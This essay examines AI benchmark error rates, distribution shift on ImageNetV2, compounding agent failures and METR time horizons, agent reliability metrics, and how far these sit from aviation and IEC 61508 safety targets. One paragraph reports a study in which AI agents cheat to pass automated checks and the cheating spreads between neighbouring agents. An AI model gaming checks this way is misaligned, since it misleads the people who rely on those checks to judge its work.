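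Combining models by vote can't produce the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 problems from Math-500 and found 17 (5.2%) that all of them missed. The correlations between pairs of models predicted fewer than half as many. But the best published score on the full test is 99.2%, or four mistakes in 500, so that model must have solved at least 13 of the 17. Some of the shared failures therefore probably came from Chen's scoring or test settings.

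### The problem of picking the right answer

When one of the models is right, someone or something still has to recognize the right answer. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well 21 models could do together on 16 tests if a right answer from any of them were always recognized. The average errors in the table follow from the accuracies it reports.

| Method | Average error | Reported average reduction |
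|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each test | 17.6% | – |
| Ideal choice of model for each question | 11.2% | 54% |
| One attempt by every model, perfect judge | 8.3% | 66% |
| Ten attempts by every model, perfect judge | 4.8% | 82% |

The reported reductions look larger than the fall in average error because they are averages of the percentage reductions on each test. A test where error falls from 2.6% to 0.5% therefore counts as much as one where the best model fails most of the time.

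The 54% figure requires knowing in advance which model is most likely to answer each question correctly. Chen tested whether software could learn to choose among 15 models on a mixture of four tests. The best single model answered 92.3% of questions correctly, and choosing the best model for each question would have raised that to 96.7%. The best of four automatic selectors achieved 9% of the possible gain, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Two did worse than always using the best single model. GPT-5 mini, given a description of each model's strengths, chose the same model for every question. Chen concludes that a question's wording gives little indication of which model will answer it correctly.

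The larger figures depend on a hypothetical judge that sees all the answers, always recognizes a right one and costs nothing. If 21 models guessed at random on a four-option multiple-choice question, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time, and the judge would pick that answer. The 100% score that Fowler and colleagues calculate for GPQA Diamond is therefore weak evidence of the models' knowledge. Even with a free judge, making ten attempts per model raises the average cost per question from $0.17 to $9.34.

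Repeated attempts can help a great deal on tasks where answers can be checked nearly perfectly. A proof checker can reject invalid proofs, and good software tests can reject most faulty programs. For most other questions, a person or another model would have to judge the answers, and the judge's mistakes would limit the gain. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and a model keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer. The accepted answer will be wrong about 0.6% of the time if the model is right on 90% of attempts, but 83% of the time if it is right on 1% of attempts.

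## Does a low error on a test hold in use?

A low test error often does not hold in use. A good classifier makes about 1.6 times as many mistakes on new photographs collected by ImageNet's original method as it does on the original test set, and the ratio tends to rise as systems improve. Errors also accumulate over long tasks, so an agent that fails at 1% of steps can fail at half of its tasks. An average error rate also shows little about how serious the mistakes are, who they harm or whether they recur.

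### Rebuilding ImageNet

The data a system handles in use differ from the data it was built and tested on, a difference researchers call distribution shift. The cleanest experiment on this shift kept it as small as possible. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs, known as ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps that had produced ImageNet's validation images. They searched Flickr for pictures with similar upload dates and had paid online workers check them under the original instructions.

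Accuracy on the new images was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower. The best classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a drop far too large to be due to chance with 10,000 images. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which is equivalent to losing roughly five years of progress. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues think the drop in accuracy is unlikely to have come from developers tuning their models to the old images over the years. If it had, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones.

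The gap looks worse when measured as a ratio of error rates. The table includes results on a rebuilt CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures, and Zhai and colleagues' later result for ViT-G/14. Most of the networks are publicly available copies, so their errors differ slightly from those in the original papers.

| Test | Network | Error on old images | Error on new images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
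| ImageNet | AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 1.3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 33.0% | 1.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best in the 2019 study) | 17.1% | 27.8% | 1.6 |
| ImageNet | ViT-G/14 (2021) | 9.55% | 16.7% | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.5% | 14.8% | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet (best in the 2019 study) | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 |

Progress therefore looks slower on the new images. From AlexNet to ViT-G/14, error fell by 0.73 orders of magnitude per decade on the old ImageNet images and by 0.58 on the new ones. In speech, the ratio was similar: the error rate of IBM's 2021 system was 1.6 times as high on CallHome as on Switchboard.

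The gap in percentage points has narrowed since 2019 but has not closed. ViT-G/14's error was about 7 points higher on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. CoCa, given only the class names, had an error of 13.7% on ImageNet, 19.3% on ImageNetV2 and 17.3% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings.

### Were the new photographs harder?

Small choices in how Recht and colleagues built the test made a large difference. Several workers looked at each candidate photograph, and the researchers recorded the share who agreed that it showed the intended class. They then built three versions of the test from the same pool, each with a different rule for using these votes. They also reviewed the photographs by hand to remove wrong labels.

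| Rule for choosing photographs | Average share of workers who agreed | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the shares for the old images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Require at least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the photographs with the most agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

The headline result comes from the version in the top row, which is closest to the original test. Results range over 14 points across the three versions, about as much as they do among all the convolutional networks in the study that came after AlexNet. So a developer could gain or lose several years of apparent progress by changing how clearly the pictures show their subjects.

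Even the matched version may have been harder than its makers intended. Each photograph received only about ten votes, so some unclear pictures got high agreement by luck, and too many of them were selected. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues collected new votes and corrected for this effect in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), which left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. The correction makes the comparison between the two tests fairer, but the classifiers still got those harder pictures wrong.

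Another reply is that many of the apparent mistakes correctly name a second object in the photograph. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) rescored 315 models to allow for this. For example, if a picture had three valid labels, they compared those labels with the model's top three guesses. Rescoring substantially narrowed the gap between the old and new tests.

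But extra objects are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Anzaku and colleagues cite an estimate that 30.0% of ImageNet's validation images and 34.4% of ImageNetV2's have more than one valid label. Even if a classifier got all of the additional 4.4% wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 4.4 points. The estimate comes from 1,000 images per test, so the true difference could be anywhere from near zero to about 8 points. ImageNetV2's multi-label images might also be harder than ImageNet's.

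The 2020 study by Shankar and colleagues is better evidence, because it counted any valid label as correct on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The models still did worse on ImageNetV2, while trained people did equally well on both, so part of the drop is a real weakness of the models.

### Faulty labels in the shifted tests

Tests derived from ImageNet also contain label errors, and Volkov and colleagues estimated how many. They looked only at images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, two models that tend to make different mistakes, gave the same answer. On ImageNet, that answer was wrong 4.74% of the time according to the corrected labels. On ImageNetV2, it disagreed with the test's own label 11.15% of the time. Across six derived tests, the disagreement rate was 1.7 to 5.8 times the rate on ImageNet.

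If wrong labels account for the whole difference, at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 labels are wrong. But this assumes that the two models are no more likely to share a mistake on the new images than on the old ones. If the new images are harder, some of the extra disagreements are real errors. The assumption is weakest for ImageNet-A, whose ratio is 5.8, because its makers chose photographs that a classifier had misclassified.

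An experiment with cropped pictures avoids most of these problems. Volkov and colleagues cropped ImageNet photographs so that each contained exactly one labeled object, and used corrected labels. On average, the crops kept 82% of the original picture.

| Model | Error on whole pictures | Error on crops | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 8.6% | 22.2% | 2.6 |
| SigLIP2-g | 11.0% | 21.1% | 1.9 |
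| Gemma 4 | 24.6% | 34.2% | 1.4 |

Extra objects can't explain this increase, and wrong labels can explain little of it. But some crops center on an object that a classifier could have ignored in the whole picture, which makes the task harder. The ranking also changed, with SigLIP2-g overtaking EVA-02. The models kept almost the same order on ImageNetV2, but a different kind of shift may change their order more.

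### Errors add up over a task

Many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out tasks by running programs, browsing websites or using other tools. An agent may have to get dozens of steps right in a row. If each step has an error rate *e*, failures are independent and any failure ruins the task, then the chance of completing *n* steps is:

success = (1 − *e*)^*n*

An agent with a 1% error rate per step succeeds at a 70-step task about 49% of the time (0.99^70). To succeed 99% of the time, it would need an error rate of about 0.014% per step, which is about 70 times lower. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would succeed more often at the same error rate.

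The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, a research organization that tests AI agents and measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. In its original 2025 study, METR used 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and found that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

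Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for how success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success then decays like a radioactive material, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

success = 0.5^(task length ÷ 50% horizon)

If doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, the 80% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is 80%) should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one.

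The published 80% horizons are somewhat shorter than the constant rate predicts. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for the other two models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio (constant rate predicts 0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
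| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts a reanalysis of METR's data in which the failure rate falls as a task goes on. It uses a Weibull curve, which adds a number *k* to the formula:

success = 0.5^((task length ÷ 50% horizon)^*k*)

The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. Every model had a *k* below 1, typically about 0.6, and *k* was much the same for newer and older models. For people doing the same tasks, *k* was about 0.37.

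A falling failure rate helps on very long tasks but makes high reliability harder to reach on short ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the two curves give:

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

On a four-hour task, the same agent would succeed 6% of the time if its failure rate were constant and 20% of the time if *k* were 0.6.

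A *k* below 1 does not prove that agents become steadier as they work. Ord pointed out in 2025 that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. An agent tends to fail the hard ones early, so the tasks it is still working on are increasingly the easy ones. The average failure rate then falls with length even if the rate within each task is constant.

The data also fit the explanation that longer tasks are harder because they require more skill, rather than because they have more steps at which the agent can fail. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats each attempt as a contest between the agent and the task, with a longer task as a stronger opponent. In the simplest version, the probability of success is 1 ÷ (1 + task length ÷ 50% horizon), so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

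The time a task takes a person may not be a good measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length. Difficulty for the AI systems was nearly flat across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. If AI systems failed at a constant rate per minute of human task time, a 30-minute task should be clearly harder than a 3-minute one.

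These disagreements matter most at the reliability that many uses require. According to Ord, METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long. He concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons with any confidence.

### How long are the horizons now?

The 50% horizon has kept growing, but METR's tasks are becoming too easy to measure it well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, the longest at the time, but Ord notes that its 80% horizon was only average.

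According to Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking*, METR had listed several newer models without time horizons by October 2026. Reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), likewise describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

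The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR times a task by averaging the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) dropped that assumption, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

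If the seven-month doubling also applied to rare failures, and the failure rate were constant throughout a task, error on short tasks would halve every seven months, or fall by about 5 orders of magnitude per decade. With *k* at 0.6, it would fall by about 3. Error on long-lived benchmarks fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 orders of magnitude per decade. But the two higher estimates extend a curve fitted mostly to tasks that agents often fail, and a small floor of random errors would make them much too high.

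### Accuracy and reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that reliability needs its own measurements. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The group used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

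The agents attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and made some of the tools fail. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Their twelve metrics fall under four headings:

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use a similar mix of actions, take them in a similar order, and cost about the same |
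| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher on tasks the agent gets right (discrimination), and a combined measure called the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how harmful the violations are |

The overall reliability score averages the top three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging could hide a rare disaster.

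In one evaluation of AI agents, accuracy rose steadily over about two years while reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the most accurate, about a fourfold reduction in error. Their reliability scores are 0.69 and 0.85, so the shortfall from a perfect score is only halved.

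Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is chance, so its stated confidence barely helped to identify its failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The overall score is harder to interpret, mainly because of how it handles consistency. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then:

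outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five of its attempts at a task scores 1 for consistent outcomes, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. But an agent that fails every time also scores 1. If a new version of that agent succeeds half the time, its score drops to 0, although most users would prefer it. On the tracker, an agent with 27.6% accuracy scores 0.76 for overall consistency, and one with 80.0% accuracy scores 0.77.

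The other parts of the score also have problems. Robustness was above 0.9 for 12 of the 15 agents, so it had little room to improve. Predictability is the Brier score, which partly measures accuracy. For example, an agent that always reports full confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy. Overall reliability therefore rose slowly partly because of how it is scored, and the separate metrics are more informative than the overall score.

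Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of metrics is subjective and that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software and used a language model to judge safety violations. According to Princeton University, an early version of their consistency formula gave zero to any task without a unanimous outcome, and some agents could find GAIA's answers in a file or online. The group fixed both problems and reports that the general trend still holds.

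A more basic objection is that sufficiently accurate agents will also be reliable, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. In *New Paper* (2026), a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes work only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, so they reject a straight-line extension of the trend, which would bring perfect reliability in about three years.

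### What an average leaves out

Two agents with the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other sometimes permanently deletes shared documents.

In a milder case from the tracker, two agents had accuracies of 79.0% and 80.0%, but the first broke a rule on about 6% of tasks and the second on about 1%. Their combined safety scores, 0.97 and 1.00, make this difference look trivial. The comparison rests on few violations, so the exact ratio is uncertain. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

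An average error rate can also hide differences between groups of speakers. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognizers on recorded interviews. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. With equal amounts of speech from both groups, the overall rate would be 27%, which is neither group's rate. If 90% of the speech came from white speakers, the overall rate would fall to about 21%, even though the systems had not improved for either group.

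How people can deal with an agent's mistakes depends on whether it fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose one agent always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has a 60% chance of success on every task. Both have an error rate of 40%. A company can learn which tasks the consistent agent fails and give them to a person, but retrying them never helps. The erratic agent would succeed at least once in five independent attempts 99% of the time, though this is useful only if someone can recognize the right result. If a customer needed the same task done correctly five times in a row, the erratic agent would succeed only 8% of the time.

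## How far are these rates from safety-critical targets, and could a test show that they had been met?

The lowest error rates in the records are mostly between 1% and 10%, while airliner rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. If error rates kept falling at the pace seen on the long-lived tests, going from the 4.3% error on Switchboard to one mistake in a million items would take about 65 to 230 years. No test described so far is large enough to show that a system had reached that rate.

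### The targets

Aviation rules are strictest about catastrophic failures, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, gives the European limit as an average probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators call failures this rare "extremely improbable", and none is expected during the entire operational life of all aircraft of the same type, according to another Sassofia article (2024). The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), is voluntary, and a manufacturer may propose another way to show that it complies with the law.

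According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion figure comes from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so the limit for each was a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even if the requirement is met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. They consider the requirement reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems.

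IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). It sets one scale for systems that work continuously or often, and another for systems that are needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown system.

| Level | Dangerous failures, continuous use | Chance of failing when needed, rare use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 per 100,000 to 1 million hours | 1% to 10% |
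| SIL 2 | 1 per 1 million to 10 million hours | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 1 per 10 million to 100 million hours | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 1 per 100 million to 1 billion hours | 0.001% to 0.01% |

Some projects have set even stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains with a target of at most one failure in a trillion hours.

### From errors per item to failures per hour

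A benchmark error rate counts mistakes per item, while most of these targets count dangerous failures per hour. Converting one into the other requires two more numbers, neither of which a benchmark provides:

dangerous failures per hour = error per decision × decisions per hour × share of errors that cause a disaster

Suppose a system makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. One in 1,000 of its wrong decisions causes a fatal accident, and the others are harmless or the next decision corrects them. To stay below one fatal accident in a billion hours, the system would need an error rate below 10^-9 ÷ (36,000 × 0.001), or about one wrong decision in 36 billion. With an error rate of 4.3%, it would cause a fatal accident about every 39 minutes.

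The share of errors that cause a disaster makes an enormous difference:

| Share of wrong decisions that cause a fatal accident | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 36 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 36 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 36 million |

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made a similar calculation at NASA for a system with ten inputs a second. They allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight and counted every wrong output as a failure, which limits the error rate to 2.78 × 10^-15 per input, or about one in 360 trillion.

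These calculations treat each decision as an independent chance to fail, but a camera that takes ten pictures a second records almost the same scene each time, so a system that misses a pedestrian in one picture will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. Its failures would then be fewer than the formula suggests, but each would last longer and be more likely to hurt someone. A test made of unrelated photographs is a poor measure of either effect.

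The scale for rarely used systems is easier to compare with a benchmark score, because both measure failures per use. An error rate of 4.3% would fall within SIL 1, but the comparison would be fair only if the test items were realistic emergencies and a mistake meant failing to act.

### How long the trends would take

If the pace stays constant, turning around the formula for orders of magnitude per decade gives the waiting time:

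years = 10 × log₁₀(current error ÷ target error) ÷ orders of magnitude per decade

Reducing the error rate from 4.3% to one in a million is a 43,000-fold decrease, or about 4.6 orders of magnitude. The table uses three of the rates found earlier: 0.2 for finding names in news articles, 0.6 for Switchboard and ImageNet's top-1 error since 2012, and 1.7 for the top-5 error of ImageNet contest winners.

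| Target error per item | Years at 0.2 per decade | Years at 0.6 | Years at 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 132 | 44 | 15 |
| 1 in 1 million | 232 | 77 | 27 |
| 1 in 36 billion (the invented system) | 460 | 153 | 54 |

The fastest rate is the least trustworthy for this purpose because it comes from five years of unusually fast progress and from a measure that allows five guesses per picture, which a system steering a vehicle would not get.

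All of these figures assume that error can fall to zero. Suppose instead that it can't fall below 1%, and that only the other 3.3 points shrink at the usual rate:

error = 1% + 3.3% × 10^(−rate × years ÷ 10)

| Years from now | 0.6 per decade, no floor | 1.7 per decade, no floor | 0.6 per decade, 1% floor | 1.7 per decade, 1% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.08% | 0.086% | 1.83% | 1.07% |
| 20 | 0.27% | 0.0017% | 1.21% | 1.00% |
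| 30 | 0.07% | 0.00003% | 1.05% | 1.00% |

With the floor, the system never gets down to one error in a million at either rate. The system itself may still become good enough if the floor comes only from wrong reference labels, but not if some recordings are too unclear for anyone to understand.

A much lower error floor would also rule out the target, and nobody could detect it in today's data. With a floor of 0.01%, the curve from 14% to 4.3% would look almost the same as with no floor. A straight line on a log-scale chart is therefore weak evidence that the line will continue for another four orders of magnitude.

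Apart from the floor, the assumed rate matters most, since the slowest and fastest rates in the table differ by a factor of more than eight. The share of errors that cause harm comes next. If that share is 1,000 times smaller, a system reaches the target 50 years sooner at 0.6 orders of magnitude per decade and 18 years sooner at 1.7. The starting error rate matters much less, and a system that starts at 1% instead of 4.3% reaches the target only about 11 years sooner at the middle rate.

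The waiting times also leave out the resources required. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, which is better than most that researchers have measured, reducing error 43,000-fold would take nearly two billion times as much data or compute unless methods improved.

### What a perfect score can show

Suppose a system reaches the target anyway. To demonstrate it, someone has to run a test, and even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting *n* independent items right in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

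(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A system with a perfect score on GPQA Diamond could therefore still have an error rate of 1.5%.

| Test | Items | Highest plausible error after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 1.5% |
| MNIST test set | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 0.006% |
| Hypothetical test | 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Hypothetical test | 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

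A single mistake raises the bound on the error rate from 3 ÷ *n* to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so a test to show a rate of at most one in a million would need about 4.7 million items instead of three million.

The labels would also have to be nearly flawless. At the trained ImageNet annotator's pace of about one picture a minute, labeling three million pictures once would take about 25 years of full-time work, and three billion would take 25,000 years.

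The formula also assumes that failures are independent and that the test items resemble those the system will handle in use. AI agents that work together can badly violate the first assumption. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others, so testing one such network is closer to running one trial than 256 independent trials.

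### Why engineers gave up on testing alone

Software engineers faced this problem long before today's AI systems. Butler and Finelli considered the most direct test, running copies of a system under realistic conditions until one fails. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing.

| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
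|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A test that stopped at the first failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, so a good test would take even longer. Flight-control systems were so expensive that few developers could afford to test more than ten copies.

An alternative is to extrapolate from the improvement seen during testing, as one might from a benchmark's record. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one bug was removed to 0.08% after six. The trend implied that the program would reach their target after 23 bugs were removed. But even if the trend held, the target would not be testable, because bugs would by then appear so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

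Testing also tends to have diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of data from a command and control system, testing for almost 12 times as long increased the estimated time between failures only 3.6-fold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

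Littlewood and Strigini approached the question through Bayesian statistics, which combines earlier beliefs about a system with the evidence from testing. For someone who starts with no information and then sees the system run for *t₀* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is:

chance of no failure = *t₀* ÷ (*t₀* + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. To have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without a failure. An observer who starts out confident in the system needs less testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from that initial belief, which engineers would need good reasons to hold.

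Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that seldom act and can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their target would take about 1.3 years. At one input a month, it would take 16 days. They warn that systems that seldom act usually take longer to process each input, and that someone still has to check whether each answer is right. The exception doesn't cover flight control, which handles at least ten inputs a second.

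Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability numerically in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. A company that only follows a standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk. This is compatible with the earlier papers, which object to claims about extremely rare failures rather than to measuring reliability at all.

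Computers have become much faster since 1993, so simulation now allows far longer tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but argue that the doubt then shifts to the simulator and the test oracle, which decides whether each output is correct. An oracle does the same job as a benchmark's reference labels, and its mistakes create the same problem.

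They also deny ever proposing a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, on the reliability that anyone can demonstrate. A few lines of code that shut down a reactor are easier to assess than a national air traffic control system. But targets had become stricter faster than the evidence had improved. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, needed a failure probability of one in 10 million per use. A later reactor design required one in a billion.

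### What they do instead

Aviation authorities have long avoided asking for a measured software error rate. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the committee behind the industry's software guidance examined methods for estimating the probability of errors and found none trustworthy enough. The guidance therefore sets out strict practices for writing, checking and documenting software. Littlewood and Strigini object that following good practice does not prove a very low failure rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, even though, by the standard's own account, such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

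Much of the safety comes from the design of the whole system. Under the European aviation rules, engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and must design the system so that no single failure is catastrophic. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), which the 2024 guidance replaced, lists redundancy or backup among the ways to achieve this and adds that a single technique is seldom enough.

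Redundancy works well against worn-out parts, because two separate pumps seldom break in the same minute, but less well against design mistakes. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, run once a second, and vote on the answer. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the versions fail independently, the vote fails with a probability of about one in 100 million per hour. If they don't, the probability could be as high as 1% per hour. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict, and language models also tend to fail together.

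Testing can't easily show whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. After 100 years of testing, engineers would probably have seen no joint failure and might conclude that the versions were independent, overestimating the system's reliability several hundredfold.

A separate monitor can be more useful than another copy of the main system if the monitor is much simpler. Suppose the main system gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one dangerous command in 10,000. If their failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in 10 million hours. Engineers could check the first figure with about 3,000 hours of operation and the second with about 30,000 dangerous commands, assuming no failures in either test. Testing the combined system to the same standard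 would take about 30 million hours. The two shorter tests are not enough if the monitor tends to miss the same difficult cases that cause the main system to fail.

Engineers can also design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines for nuclear power never allowed anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 uses, so a plant that needed better protection had to get it from something else. The target itself can also be modest, as in their example of robotic surgery, where human error is common enough that even a moderately reliable machine might reduce the risk.

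Finally, engineers can gather evidence from devices in use. A million devices running 1,000 hours a year each accumulate a billion hours annually. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, three years without a dangerous failure would support a claim of one in a billion per hour. But users bear the risk while this record builds up, and a major software update can invalidate it. Companies replace AI models every few months, so few versions will have a long record.

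Good records can also end abruptly. Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

### When an average is enough

How much these error rates matter depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. In *Low-stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, only the system's average behavior matters, over a period much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

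Christiano's formal version limits how much worse a system does than an aligned one, meaning one that does what people want. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions before the system can learn from its latest data, and *T* the total number of decisions. The total loss should then grow no faster than:

ρ × *k* × √*T*

Suppose one decision can cost at most $1 and the system makes 1,000 decisions before it can learn from a mistake. Ignoring a constant factor, the bound on the total loss over 100 million decisions is about $10 million, or ten cents per decision. Over 10 billion decisions, the bound falls to one cent per decision. If a single decision can cost $10 billion, the bound is too large to be useful.

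In low-stakes settings, an ordinary benchmark is mostly enough to show whether a system meets its target error rate. If a photo search system has an error rate of 1%, a test on 10,000 representative pictures measures it to within about 0.2 percentage points. If users start taking different kinds of pictures, the system may do badly for a while, but the mistakes do little harm and the company can retrain it. In high-stakes settings, developers can't wait for mistakes and then retrain, because the first serious one may be irreversible.

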